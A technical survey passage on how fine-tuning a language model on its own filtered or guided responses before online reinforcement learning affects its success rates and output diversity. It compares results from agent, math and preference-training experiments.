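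The online stage used DAPO, a variant of GRPO that drops zero-signal groups and gives each token equal weight. Each group had ten attempts, and long attempts incurred a penalty. The first part of this stage allowed up to 40 turns. The second allowed 80 turns and a longer context, and left out tasks that the policy had never solved or already solved about two thirds of the time. The table shows success rates in percent. The SWE-rebench columns cover newer tasks, from two months not in the training set.

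| Model | Verified, one attempt | Verified, ten attempts | SWE-rebench, May | SWE-rebench, June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 11.4 | 31.0 | 14.5 | 14.6 |
| After the offline stage | 20.5 | 43.0 | 22.5 | 21.0 |
| After the first online part | 35.7 | 54.6 | 36.5 | 31.2 |
| After the second online part | 39.0 | 58.4 | 35.0 | 31.7 |

The offline stage nearly doubled the success rate on SWE-bench Verified, and the online stage nearly doubled it again. The last gain, from 35.7% to 39.0%, may be partly due to the researchers testing the final model with a longer context than the two intermediate ones.

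Golubev and colleagues did not run online RL from the original model, but the column for ten attempts gives a rough idea of what would have happened, because the online stage also uses groups of ten attempts per task. On tasks like those in the benchmark, about 31% of groups would have contained a success without the warm start, and about 43% with it. (If every task had the average pass rate of 11.4%, the figure without the warm start would be 70%, so the original model's successes were concentrated on a minority of tasks.) With successes to learn from on nearly a third of the tasks, online RL from the original model would probably have made progress, though more slowly at first.

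Building the offline dataset also took roughly 72,500 attempts. The first part of the online stage used 3,000 attempts per iteration (300 tasks with ten attempts each), so the same amount of sampling would have been enough for about 24 more iterations, while the whole online stage took a little over 100. A fair comparison would give those extra iterations to the run without a warm start. Golubev and colleagues list one agent, DeepSWE, whose developers describe their method as training from scratch with RL. DeepSWE improved from 23.0% to 42.2% on the same benchmark, but it used a different base model that started with twice the success rate.

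Repairing formatting offline still makes sense because the environment reports exactly which turns were malformed, and masking uses that information. The online stage gives every token in an attempt the same advantage, so a malformed command in a successful attempt gets the same credit as the command that fixed the bug.

One weakness of the offline stage was that it discarded every failed attempt. In many of the longest attempts, the agent repeated itself in a loop. Golubev and colleagues warn against dropping such attempts from online training, because the agent then gets no penalty for looping and may do it more often. A filtered warm start always drops them, so the online stage has to correct the looping.

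### Phone-control agents

The earlier *DigiRL* experiment (Bai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) applied the two stages to an agent that operates Android phones. The agent sees screenshots and taps, swipes and types to carry out instructions such as finding a product on a shopping site. The starting model, AutoUI, has about 1.3 billion parameters and had already learned from human demonstrations. Before the two stages, it completed 14.6% of general test tasks and 17.7% of shopping tasks. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro judged success from the screenshots, with an average error rate of 2.8% measured against human judgment.

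AutoUI itself generated the offline data for the two-stage runs, making 608 attempts at general tasks and 528 at shopping tasks. Given its success rates on the training tasks, fewer than 80 attempts in each set would have succeeded.

Bai and colleagues trained on successful attempts, but only on the steps that seemed to help. A small network predicts the chance of success, $V$, from the current screen. The advantage of step $h$, for any step before the last, is

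$$A_h = \lambda^{H-h}\, r + \big(1-\lambda^{H-h}\, r\big)\big(V_{h+1} - V_h\big)$$

where $r$ is 1 for a successful attempt and 0 otherwise, $H$ is the final step, and $\lambda$ is 0.5. The first term credits steps close to a success, and the second credits steps that improve the predicted chance of one. Training imitates a step only if its advantage is above $1/H$, or 0.1 for a ten-step task. Take a step that comes three steps before the end of a successful attempt. If it raises the predicted chance from 50% to 60%, its advantage is 0.21 and it stays in the data. If it lowers the chance to 40%, its advantage is 0.04 and training ignores it, even though the attempt succeeded.

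In the online stage, a second network predicts how often the policy completes each instruction, and training favors unlikely successes. A success scores 0.8 if the predicted rate was 20% and 0.1 if it was 90%.

The table compares this method with rejection-sampling fine-tuning, which Bai and colleagues call filtered behavior cloning. The offline-only runs used 1,552 attempts for general tasks and 1,296 for shopping. The two-stage runs used smaller offline sets and then about 1,000 online attempts, so the totals are similar.

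| Training | General tasks | Shopping tasks |
|---|---|---|
| AutoUI, no further training | 14.6 | 17.7 |
| Rejection-sampling fine-tuning, offline only | 50.7 | 45.8 |
| Rejection-sampling fine-tuning, offline then online | 61.5 | 57.8 |
| DigiRL, offline only | 62.8 | 45.8 |
| DigiRL, offline then online | 71.9 | 67.2 |

Both methods did better when the later attempts came from the policy as it improved, which supports including an online stage. These results don't show whether the warm start helped, because no run skipped the offline stage. The ablations removed other components, such as the step-level advantage.

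Even the benefit of the online stage is somewhat uncertain, because part of it may come from seeing the current versions of the websites. The websites had changed by the time Bai and colleagues started the two-stage runs, so the offline data were already out of date. In a separate test, a frozen policy got worse within days, while one that kept training did not.

The offline stage could plausibly help agents recover from their own mistakes, which agents trained only on human demonstrations often failed to do. One such agent opened the voice input by accident and stayed there until it ran out of steps. People giving demonstrations rarely make such mistakes, so their data contain few examples of how to undo them. The agent's own successful attempts can include both the mistake and the recovery. Bai and colleagues found that RL reduced this kind of failure more consistently than any other.

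*Digi-Q* (Bai, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by several of the same researchers, reconsiders whether phone control needs an online stage. DigiRL's networks can evaluate only the action the agent took. Digi-Q instead uses stored attempts to train a network that predicts the outcome of any action on a given screen. The policy then proposes several actions for each stored screen, the network ranks them, and the policy learns to imitate the best one. None of this requires new interaction with a phone. Digi-Q did 21.2% better, in relative terms, than the best earlier offline method, and in some cases matched methods that use online interaction. How much an online stage adds therefore depends on how well the offline method uses its data.

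### A second warm start after online training

Rejection sampling can also come between two rounds of online RL. One team trained an 8-billion-parameter vision-language model with online RL, then used it to sample new responses to the problems in their fine-tuning dataset. They replaced a stored response whenever a reward model rated the new one higher. They then fine-tuned a new starting model on the updated dataset and ran online RL again. The resulting model averaged 62.24 on math benchmarks, compared with 60.37 after a single round of online RL from the same original model.

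This comparison includes a run without the extra offline stage, but the better model also had a second round of online RL, which could account for some or all of the 1.87-point difference. The new samples came from a policy that had already been through RL, so the offline stage passed on what that policy had learned. The result therefore doesn't show whether samples from the original model would have helped. The updated dataset also still included responses from other models.

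### Building a solution from parts the model can already solve

Rejection sampling produces no data when a model never succeeds at a task. In *Compositional Self-Improvement*, Shin, Chen and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem for tasks that can be split into smaller ones. The model solves each part separately, a fixed rule combines the answers into a full solution, and the model trains on the result. Unlike the experiments on software and phone agents, their experiments include online RL without the warm start as a comparison.

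In one experiment, a small Transformer with 14.2 million parameters had to apply a chain of functions to a string of letters. One function might rotate the string, and another might capitalize some letters. The model had learned 21 functions, alone and in pairs, before RL training on chains of five. It had to write out every intermediate string and the final one.

Direct RL generated 80 million tokens without finding a correct solution, so every group was a zero-signal group. Each token is a single character and a full solution takes around 80, so 80 million tokens is probably about a million attempts.

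For the warm start, a controller prompted the model to apply one function at a time, each to the model's previous output, and joined the outputs into a full solution. Shin and colleagues built 512 solutions this way and fine-tuned the model on them for only 24 updates. They did not check whether the solutions were correct, but an audit afterwards found that 77% were. This is roughly the rate expected if the model gets each of five steps right 95% of the time, since $0.95^5 \approx 0.77$.

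They repeated the experiment with chains of four functions. They also repeated it with Qwen3.5-2B, a 2-billion-parameter model, on Python programs that apply three functions in sequence. For Python, the model wrote each function separately and a fixed wrapper called them in order, which gave correct programs 94% of the time. The warm-started runs generated half as many tokens as direct RL, including the tokens used to build the warm-start data. The table shows test accuracy in percent. The last column shows the original model's accuracy when it solves the test problems one part at a time, without further training.

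| Task | Original model | After warm start | After warm start and RL | RL alone, twice the tokens | Original model, one part at a time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strings, five functions | 0.0 | 11.5 | 19.2 | 0.0 | 77.3 |
| Strings, four functions | 0.2 | 38.7 | 50.1 | under 3 | 85.4 |
| Strings, four length-preserving functions | 0.0 | 47.5 | 61.7 | under 3 | 90.0 |
| Python, three functions | 3.3 | 22.1 | 55.6 | 54.3 | 92.2 |

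On all three string tasks, online RL progressed steadily after the warm start but barely progressed without it. The warm start also raised accuracy more than the online stage did. On five-function chains, for example, 24 supervised updates added 11.5 points and online RL added another 7.7.

The last column shows that the original models already had most of the skills they needed. They could apply each function but couldn't carry out a whole chain in one response. The trained models still scored well below the figures in that column, so even the successful runs taught the models to do in one response only part of what they could do with step-by-step help.

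The researchers guided the generation of these data by supplying the decomposition and the rule for joining the parts. On five-function chains, ordinary rejection sampling would have left the dataset empty, so the result supports warm starts from composed solutions but gives little evidence about whether plain self-generated ones help.

The method also needs a model that solves the individual parts reliably. In experiments without an online stage, Shin and colleagues trained models to find routes through chains of rooms, using the models' own single-room routes as the parts. After twelve rounds of this training, a model that solved 99.4% of single rooms reached an average accuracy of 80.9% on chains of 2 to 13 rooms, while one that solved 79.9% of single rooms reached only 19.4%.

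Joining correct parts does not always produce a correct solution either. In another task, the model had to find the longest run of repeated symbols in a string. The joining rule picked the longer of the runs in the two halves, so no composed solution could contain a run longer than those in its halves. Accuracy fell towards zero on test strings where a run crossed the middle and was three symbols longer than any run within either half.

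### Faster starts and higher final scores

A warm start can shorten online training, or it can lead to a model that online RL alone would not have reached. The Python result is evidence for the first. If every problem had the average pass rate, the share of mixed groups of eight would be 24% for the original model and 86% after the warm start. The true shares are probably lower, because problems differ in difficulty and the accuracy figures come from greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token. Direct RL still had some successes to learn from, and with twice the tokens it came within 1.3 points of the warm-started run, or about seven of the 512 test problems. The warm-started run stopped at half the budget, so it is unknown whether it would have stayed ahead with equal training.

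The string tasks are the best evidence that a warm start raises the final score, since direct RL made almost no progress with twice the tokens. But the conclusion holds only for the budgets that Shin and colleagues tried. The original model solved a few problems on four-function chains, so a much longer run of direct RL might eventually have learned from them.

At the other extreme, Kakkar and colleagues' database model answered most questions correctly before training, and the warm start raised its accuracy after online RL by less than a point.

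The software and phone agents fall between these extremes, with initial success rates of 11% to 18%. For the software agent, the ten-attempt results suggest that the warm start mainly sped up the beginning of online RL. Bai and colleagues report no ten-attempt results for AutoUI, the phone agent, but it succeeded often enough to give online RL some successes to reinforce. Neither experiment included a control without the warm start, so neither can show that the warm start raised the final score.

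In the software, phone and string experiments, the original model seems to have struggled mainly to apply skills it already had. The software agent solved 31% of benchmark tasks at least once in ten attempts, nearly three times its single-attempt rate, and its commands often failed because they were badly formatted. The phone agent could navigate, but got stuck after mistakes. The string model could apply each function but not a chain of five. A warm start suits such faults because the model's own successes, or solutions built from parts it generated, already contain the correct behavior. If a model lacks the underlying skill, it will rarely succeed, and its composed solutions will mostly be wrong.

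A small amount of training was enough in each case. The software agent's offline stage took about 50 updates and the string model's took 24, while each phone agent started from a few hundred attempts. One would expect this when fine-tuning only has to make an existing behavior more reliable. But none of the three groups varied the length of the offline stage before online RL, so their results don't show that a longer one would have been worse.

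## Hard problems and the loss of diversity

Warm starts have worked less well on problems that a model almost never solves than on the software and phone tasks. On these problems, a warm start can raise single-attempt accuracy but make the model's responses so similar that online RL soon stops finding new successes to reinforce.

### How one stored solution narrows a policy

Suppose a model can solve a problem by four methods. It succeeds with method A in 0.4% of attempts, with B in 0.3%, with C in 0.2% and with D in 0.1%, so its pass rate is 1%. The developers sample until they get one correct response, which takes 100 attempts on average, and add only that response to the dataset. The response has a 40% chance of using A and a 10% chance of using D. Whichever method it uses, the dataset leaves out the other three.

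Say the stored response uses method A. Fine-tuning makes A more likely, so everything else must become less likely. The table assumes that the probabilities of all other responses shrink by the same factor. It also includes a second problem, on which the model tries the methods equally often but only C works.

| | Before | A raised to 50% | A raised to 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass rate, first problem | 1% | 50% | 95% |
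| Pass rate, second problem | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| Pass@64, second problem | 12% | 6.2% | 0.6% |
| Groups of eight with a success, second problem | 1.6% | 0.8% | 0.08% |

Going from the middle column to the last nearly doubles the score on the first problem but cuts the chance of solving the second within 64 attempts by a factor of ten. An online run that starts from the last column will almost never produce a success with method C.

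Repeated epochs also teach the model the exact wording of the stored response. In this example, the filtered policy $\pi^*$ makes each correct response only 100 times as likely. A 10,000-token solution whose tokens have an average log-probability of −0.3 starts with a probability of about $e^{-3000}$, so it is still extremely unlikely under $\pi^*$. Memorizing the solution raises its probability by a factor of roughly $e^{3000}$. The KL divergence from the starting policy is 4.6 for $\pi^*$ and 3,000 for a policy that always outputs the stored response. Memorizing a single response minimizes the loss if it is the only correct response to the prompt in the dataset, but not if the dataset has many different ones.

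### PrefixRL: four ways to use one success per problem

Setlur and colleagues compared a warm start with several alternatives on very hard math problems. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct and a version of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that they had first fine-tuned on long reasoning examples. The 1,000 training problems were ones that the Llama model had failed in all 512 samples, which would happen less than 5% of the time for a problem with a pass rate above about 0.6%. They then sampled each model until it had one correct response to every problem, so the stored responses were strictly self-generated.

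They compared four main ways of training:

- Direct online RL ignores the stored responses. It used 8 to 64 attempts per problem.
- The warm start fine-tunes on the stored responses and then runs online RL.
- Off-policy RL adds the stored response to the update whenever all of the model's own attempts fail, and weights its tokens by importance ratios.
- PrefixRL, the method the paper proposes, gives the model the opening of a stored response and has it write the rest. Each response supplies three openings, cut at random points between 40% and 80% of its length. The model trains on these 3,000 prefixed problems and the 1,000 original ones.

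All the results below are for problems without a prefix. At equal compute, PrefixRL's final accuracy on the training problems was 45 points higher than the warm start's for Llama and 30 points higher for Qwen. The warm start was the best alternative to PrefixRL, so it did beat direct RL. PrefixRL matched the warm start's reward with about half the compute and, for Llama, ended with more than three times its accuracy. These figures imply final accuracies of around 20% for the warm-started Llama model and around 65% for the PrefixRL one.

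The comparison includes the compute used to find the stored responses. For a model with $N$ parameters, Setlur and colleagues count $2ND$ operations for generating $D$ tokens and $6ND$ for training on them. If each attempt is $D$ tokens long, a success that takes 1,000 attempts requires about $2{,}000ND$ operations to find, and each epoch of training on it requires $6ND$. Ten epochs use as much compute as 30 more attempts, which makes it tempting to reuse a rare success many times. Because the prefix supplies much of each response, PrefixRL's batches also needed less than half as many sampled tokens as direct RL's, which probably accounts for part of its efficiency.

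The gains carried over to new problems. On the AIME 2025 competition, PrefixRL raised Llama's single-attempt accuracy from 38.2% to 61.3%. With compute matched, it finished 12 points ahead of the warm start. Its lead in pass@k grew from 18 points at eight attempts to 28 points at 64, so the model had not gained accuracy by losing diversity.

### Entropy and pass@64 after the warm start

The warm-started model had much lower entropy than the others when online RL began, and its entropy kept falling, to as low as 0.01. At that entropy, the model gives one token a probability of about 99.9%. If every position in a 10,000-token response had this entropy, the model would choose a token other than the most likely one about 13 times. Its responses would still differ in wording, but they would have few chances to branch into another method.

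Single-attempt accuracy was higher with the warm start, but pass@64 dropped after about 100 iterations of online RL. Setlur and colleagues conclude that online RL mostly made the model more likely to generate solutions it could already produce after fine-tuning. PrefixRL preserved most of the entropy, and pass@32 on its training problems rose steadily while the other methods largely leveled off.

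Deng and colleagues describe a pattern from earlier experiments that could explain such a stall. During online RL, reward $R$ and entropy $H$ roughly follow

$$R = -a\,e^{H} + b$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to the run. The reward is highest when entropy reaches zero, so a run that starts at entropy $H_0$ can gain at most $a(e^{H_0}-1)$. This is $0.35a$ for a starting entropy of 0.3 and $0.01a$ for one of 0.01. The formula is only a rough guide to warm starts, because fine-tuning can change both constants.

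Off-policy RL failed differently. As the policy changed, the stored responses became very unlikely under it, some of their tokens had importance weights as small as 0.001, and clipping biased the gradient. The gradient eventually spiked, and the training reward collapsed.

### Why prefixes avoid the problem

PrefixRL never trains the model to reproduce the stored tokens. They are part of the prompt, and the gradient comes only from the tokens the current policy generates after them.

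The prefix also makes success more common, which leaves fewer groups without a training signal. On five example problems, accuracy stayed near zero until the prefix included a key step, then jumped.

To test whether a model learns more than how to finish solutions that someone else started, Setlur and colleagues trained some models on prefixed problems alone. Accuracy improved first for prefixes about as long as those in training, then for shorter ones, and finally for problems with no prefix. This took longer when training used only very long prefixes, but 800 steps still produced a measurable gain. The model also did more than copy the method in the prefix, since it could abandon that method for a rarer one, as it did with the Erdős–Gallai theorem.

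They also prove that any policy that maximizes the PrefixRL objective, which adds the prefixed problems, maximizes the ordinary objective too, as long as the stored responses are correct and some policy in the model class can reproduce them all.

### POPE: a warm start on guided solutions

*POPE* (Qu, Setlur and colleagues, 2026) used prefixes from reference solutions, such as those written by people. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on 256 problems, each of which it had failed in all 128 samples. For each problem, they looked for the shortest prefix that let the model succeed at least once. Their method, also called POPE, runs online RL on an equal mix of problems with and without these prefixes.

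They compared POPE with two kinds of supervised fine-tuning. One used the complete reference solutions. The other used the same openings as POPE, each followed by a correct completion written by the original model. The responses in the second set are guided rather than self-generated, and fine-tuning on them teaches the model to produce openings it would hardly ever write itself. The table shows accuracy in percent.

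| Training | Hard problems, one attempt | Hard problems, 16 attempts | AIME 2025, one attempt | AIME 2025, 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6 | 7.4 | 48.1 | 77.3 |
| Direct RL | 13.6 | 32.9 | 49.6 | 81.4 |
| Fine-tuning on reference solutions | 2.0 | 12.4 | 33.9 | 64.1 |
| Fine-tuning on openings and own completions | 5.1 | 24.5 | 38.1 | 77.6 |
| POPE | 15.5 | 42.5 | 53.1 | 82.6 |

Fine-tuning on the model's own completions did less damage than fine-tuning on whole reference solutions, but it still lowered single-attempt accuracy on AIME by ten points. The paper does not make clear whether the two fine-tuning rows include the online stage. It introduces both methods as fine-tuning followed by RL, but later describes RL on top of the fine-tuned model as a further experiment.

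In a clearer test of a warm start, Qu and colleagues ran online RL from the model fine-tuned on openings and completions. The model's entropy collapsed and stayed low throughout. It solved practically no more of the hard problems than direct RL did, while POPE solved substantially more.

An uneven mix of problems can also stall online RL. When Qu and colleagues added 256 easier problems to direct RL, final single-attempt accuracy on the hard problems was 8.2%, compared with 13.6% without them. With about 1,000 easier problems, it was 2.2%. They attribute this to *ray interference*, the tendency of RL to keep improving on problems where it already earns reward at the expense of the others. With POPE's openings, accuracy stayed near 14% in both mixtures. A warm start that teaches the model to solve some of its training problems but not others would create the same imbalance.

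### How well did the researchers tune the warm start?

Setlur is a lead author of both papers, so they are not independent tests. Both also propose an alternative to the warm start, and researchers usually put more effort into tuning their own method than the baseline.

The PrefixRL paper lists the learning rate and batch size for its RL runs, but not the learning rate or number of epochs for fine-tuning. Qu and colleagues fine-tuned for three epochs at a learning rate of $10^{-5}$, ten times the rate in their online stage. Both papers discuss stopping fine-tuning earlier, but neither tests it. Setlur and colleagues did give the warm-started runs larger groups, and their reward curves show stable training, so the baseline was not simply broken.

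The data were also about as unfavorable as possible for a warm start, since they included only extremely hard problems, with one response to each. With more data, a warm start can broaden the set of problems a model solves, as it did for Golubev and colleagues' software agent and Kakkar and colleagues' database model.

A 45-point gap is too large for better tuning to close easily, so PrefixRL would probably still have done better on these problems. The entropy collapse is more likely to depend on the settings, since the number of epochs, the learning rate and the number of responses per problem all affect how closely a model memorizes its data.

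### Online training narrows coverage too

Like the offline stage, online RL can reduce diversity. In *The Invisible Leash?*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after online RL, question by question. They counted a question as solved if at least one sample was correct, and drew up to 8,192 samples per math question. After online RL, one 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 48 questions that it had not solved before, but failed on 175 that it had. All eight trained models lost more questions than they gained, although the margins were small for some of the larger ones.

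Some of these changes are due to luck, because a model may solve a very hard question in one set of samples and miss it in the next. But luck alone would produce about as many gains as losses. Wrong responses that pass the check are a bigger concern with thousands of samples, since a model that guesses more widely has more chances to reach the right answer by chance.

The losses can build up during training. In a run on another 1.5-billion-parameter model, pass@256 on a set of olympiad problems fell from 88.0% to 79.7% over 300 steps. After 30 steps, the model could solve 13 problems within 256 attempts that it couldn't solve before training, but it could no longer solve 22 others. By the end, it had gained 5 and lost 61.

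Wu and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same math dataset with either online RL or supervised fine-tuning. On the Minerva benchmark, the RL model had higher single-attempt accuracy than the fine-tuned model (40.8% versus 36.0%). With 256 attempts, however, the fine-tuned model solved 66.9% of the questions, the original model 63.2%, and the RL model 55.2%. So supervised training doesn't have to narrow a policy. Deng and colleagues found a similar pattern on 60 competition problems. Fine-tuning on another model's solutions raised pass@k, and online RL afterwards made the answers less varied without raising pass@k further. Outside solutions can add methods that the model never samples, which filtering its own responses cannot do.

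Token entropy can also miss this narrowing. For one model, Wu and colleagues found that average token entropy rose from 0.44 to 0.52 during online RL, while the entropy of its final answers fell from 1.30 to 0.66. The model became less certain of each token on average but gave the same final answer more often. When a problem has one right answer, this consistency is useful if the model settles on that answer. The drop in pass@64 is therefore stronger evidence against Setlur and colleagues' warm start than the drop in entropy.

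### Storing several solutions per problem

The most obvious remedy is to keep more than one correct response. For the earlier problem with four methods, the table shows how many of the methods a dataset contains on average, and how many samples it takes to collect the responses at two pass rates.

| Correct responses kept | Methods included, on average | Chance of including method D | Samples at a 1% pass rate | Samples at a 0.1% pass rate |
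|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 10% | 100 | 1,000 |
| 4 | 2.6 | 34% | 400 | 4,000 |
| 8 | 3.3 | 57% | 800 | 8,000 |
| 16 | 3.8 | 81% | 1,600 | 16,000 |

Four responses cover more than half of the methods. But the compute required grows in proportion to the number of responses, and it is highest on the problems where a warm start would be most useful. Setlur and colleagues expect that preventing the collapse would require a much larger set of stored responses, and they object to the extra compute. They did not test a larger set, so the number needed is unknown.

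### Selecting responses with high entropy

Developers can instead choose more varied responses from those they already have. Deng and colleagues selected high-entropy responses, which raised pass@k but somewhat lowered single-attempt accuracy. They measured these effects on the fine-tuned model, so their results don't show whether online RL would turn the higher pass@k into accuracy. The TailSFT experiments suggest that it could.

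Selecting for uncertainty can also add lower-quality text to the training data. In a separate online experiment, Deng and colleagues gave extra weight to either high-probability or low-probability responses. Favoring low-probability responses kept entropy higher but led to lower accuracy. About 7% of that model's responses had faults such as garbled text, mixed languages or badly formatted answers, compared with about 3% when training favored high-probability responses. Checking that the final answer is correct won't remove all such faults from an offline dataset.

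### Stopping early, or adding entropy later

Stopping the offline stage early limits memorization without extra computation. In the four-method example, this would mean stopping near the middle column of the first table instead of the last column. Qu and colleagues object that a model trained too little on the reference solutions has high entropy and doesn't write reliably in either its own style or that of the solutions. This objection is weaker for self-generated responses because they are already in the model's style.

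Restoring variety during the online stage seems harder. When Qu and colleagues added a bonus for high entropy to online RL on their hard problems, entropy grew out of control and the model solved about as many problems as without the bonus. Loosening GRPO's clipping to allow larger updates on rare successes had much the same effect. When they rewarded the model for solving a problem at least once in $k$ attempts, results got worse as $k$ increased. All three runs started from the original model rather than a collapsed one, but they show that random variation at each token is a poor substitute for different methods.

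### Limiting each update

*Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* applies PPO's clipping to the offline stage. In place of the usual log-probability, it maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\min\big(\rho_t,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\big)\big], \qquad \rho_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

where $\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$ is a recent copy of the model. With $\varepsilon = 0.28$, a token stops contributing to the gradient once it is 28% more likely than it was under the copy. In the main experiments, the copy was refreshed every eight updates. The clip therefore limits the speed of training more than the total distance, since a token can become about 12 times as likely over ten refreshes.

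Over about ten epochs of training on long math solutions, entropy fell sharply after each epoch with ordinary fine-tuning but stayed much steadier with the proximal version. The table shows average accuracy on six math benchmarks before and after online RL.

| Model and offline method | After the offline stage | After online RL |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, ordinary | 48.0 | 52.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, proximal | 47.0 | 53.3 |
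| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, ordinary | 36.8 | 40.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, proximal | 35.9 | 41.8 |

For both models, the proximal version scored about a point lower than ordinary fine-tuning before online RL and about a point higher afterwards. This is what one would expect if the proximal version had preserved some room for exploration, but the effect is small. The benefit was larger outside math. After online RL, Qwen scored 73.7% on the instruction-following test IFEval with the proximal version and 53.9% with ordinary fine-tuning.

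The training data came from an outside dataset, so the experiment doesn't measure the effect on self-generated responses. The clip would probably affect fewer tokens in those responses, because most of their tokens already have a probability above 78% and so cannot become 28% more likely. It would act mainly on the uncertain tokens, where a response can still switch to a different method. In the math runs, the clip most affected tokens such as "wait" and "alternatively".

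## Self-generated responses compared with a teacher's

Training a model on a filtered set of its own responses cannot teach it a method it never uses, and long training on a few of those responses can make it lose some of its existing methods. A stronger model's responses can teach those missing methods, but they may contain behavior that the student can copy but not continue.

### Staying close or adding something new

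When a model trains on its own responses, every partial response in the data is one it could reach by itself, which isn't true of a teacher's responses. Suppose a student imitates a teacher on a 20-turn task and has a 5% chance of departing from the teacher's usual course at each turn. It stays on that course for all 20 turns in only $0.95^{20} \approx 36\%$ of attempts. In the rest, it ends up in situations the teacher's data may not cover.

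*Beyond Corrected Actions* describes a clear failure of this kind. The researchers fine-tuned three small models on attempts by a stronger model, Gemma 4 31B, to buy products in a simulated online store. Gemma bought a suitable product 53.1% of the time. Training lowered the small models' success rates from between 24.3% and 43.1% to between 15.0% and 19.1%. They searched for one item after another until they ran out of turns, apparently because they had learned how Gemma explores but not when it stops. But the same kind of training helped all three models on customer-service tasks, where the weakest improved from 24.5% to 50.4%.

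Self-generated data carry the opposite risk, that training changes very little. In *Understanding the Synergy Between SFT, RLVR, and OPD in LLM Post-Training*, Acikgoz, Li and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-14B on its own correct solutions to math problems. They sampled four solutions per problem and kept one correct solution if there were any. The model's accuracy barely changed, whereas online RL on the same problems raised it from 42.1% to about 57%. Golubev and colleagues' software agent, by contrast, nearly doubled its success rate after training on its own successes, probably because formatting mistakes had kept it from using skills it already had. Qwen3-14B had already been trained extensively on reasoning, so it may have had fewer such mistakes to correct.

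### Olmo 3: preference pairs from two other models

Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, compare online RL with and without an offline preference stage. They work at the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes its models' training data and intermediate checkpoints. They trained a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model with supervised fine-tuning on long reasoning examples, then DPO, then online RL with a variant of GRPO. To measure what DPO contributed, they ran 1,000 steps of online RL from each of two checkpoints, one taken after DPO and one after supervised fine-tuning alone.

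The table shows the average score over ten benchmarks, along with four of the individual scores. GPQA tests science knowledge, LiveCodeBench tests programming, and IFEval tests instruction following.

| Training | Average | AIME 2025 | GPQA | LiveCodeBench | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 70.1 | 57.6 | 45.8 | 67.8 | 77.9 |
| Supervised, then DPO | 72.7 | 62.7 | 48.6 | 75.1 | 75.9 |
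| Supervised, then RL | 71.9 | 62.4 | 42.7 | 70.7 | 82.8 |
| Supervised, then DPO, then RL | 74.1 | 64.2 | 50.2 | 73.4 | 82.3 |

The run with DPO started 2.6 points ahead and finished 2.2 points ahead on average, so online RL preserved most of the lead. DPO alone scored higher than 1,000 steps of RL alone. Each checkpoint had only one run, so small differences on single benchmarks may be noise.

The DPO checkpoint had lower entropy than the supervised one but higher pass@k on AIME for k up to 32. In Setlur and colleagues' warm-started runs, by contrast, pass@64 fell along with entropy.

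Both responses in each DPO pair came from models other than the one being trained. Qwen3-32B generated the preferred response, and Qwen3-0.6B, a model about fifty times smaller, generated the rejected one. No judge compared the two, because the larger model's response is usually better. Ettinger and colleagues call this *delta learning*, after earlier work by Geng and colleagues. The idea is that the difference in quality within a pair matters more than the quality of either response.

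The gradient of DPO suggests why this can work. At the first update, DPO changes the weights in the direction

$$\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)$$

while supervised fine-tuning on the preferred response uses only the first term. If both responses have an unfamiliar style, its effects on the two terms partly cancel. What remains is mostly the difference between stronger and weaker reasoning. That difference can be useful even if the preferred response is no better than what the student already writes.

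A test on an earlier checkpoint, which averaged 70.3, fits this account. Further supervised training on Qwen3-32B's responses lowered the average to 64.5, and all ten benchmark scores fell. DPO on the same responses, paired with the small model's, instead raised the average to 72.9. The harm from imitation is surprising, since Qwen3-32B averaged 83.2. Ettinger and colleagues conjecture that its responses were weaker than the examples the student had already learned from.

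Large contrasts also helped when a judge chose the pairs. For a second model that answers without long reasoning, Ettinger and colleagues had GPT-4.1 compare responses from mostly strong models. Training on these pairs gave an average score of 55.4, no better than the 55.5 from an older dataset. When they added responses from weaker models and always used the worst response as the rejected one, the average rose to 57.4.

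Self-generated pairs may lack this contrast, because correct and wrong solutions from the same policy are often very similar. A checker makes the labels more reliable but doesn't make the responses more different. Developers could take the rejected response from an early checkpoint of the same model, which would increase the contrast and keep the pair self-generated. It isn't yet known whether this works as well as using Qwen3-0.6B's responses.

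Pairing a large model with a small one also trains for longer responses, since larger models tend to write more. In a fifth of the pairs for the second model, the preferred response was at least 564 tokens longer. Ettinger and colleagues limited the difference to 100 tokens in the chat data. The resulting checkpoint scored lower on math before online RL but improved more steadily during it. As in the TailSFT experiments, the lower-scoring checkpoint ended up ahead. The researchers suggest that shorter responses made better use of the 8,000 tokens allowed during RL.

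### Thomson: a mixture of sources

*Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) also puts DPO before online RL, in a much larger model for legal, tax and news work. The team, at Thomson Reuters, started from the open-weight model Qwen3.5-397B and continued its pretraining on professional documents. They then ran two stages of DPO, which they chose because supervised fine-tuning quickly damaged the model's general abilities, even with a broad mixture of data. But they added a supervised term to the DPO loss, which keeps the preferred responses from becoming less likely.

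For part of the first stage, several open models answered each prompt, and a judge from a different model family ranked the answers. The highest-ranked answer became the preferred response. The rejected response was either the runner-up or the answer from the model being trained, if that answer ranked third or lower. These pairs used the model's own answers only as rejected responses.

Other pairs used the model's own writing more favorably. As the model reasoned through a question, a critic with access to an expert-written document containing the answer gave it one hint at a time. A judge with access to the same document then compared the result with the model's unaided answers and with answers from other models. Because of the hints, these responses are not strictly self-generated.

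The second stage prepared the model for research tasks with search tools. Each pair consisted of a better and a worse continuation of the same partial attempt, both starting at an important decision. This stage targeted faults such as inventing sources and failing to use the available tools.

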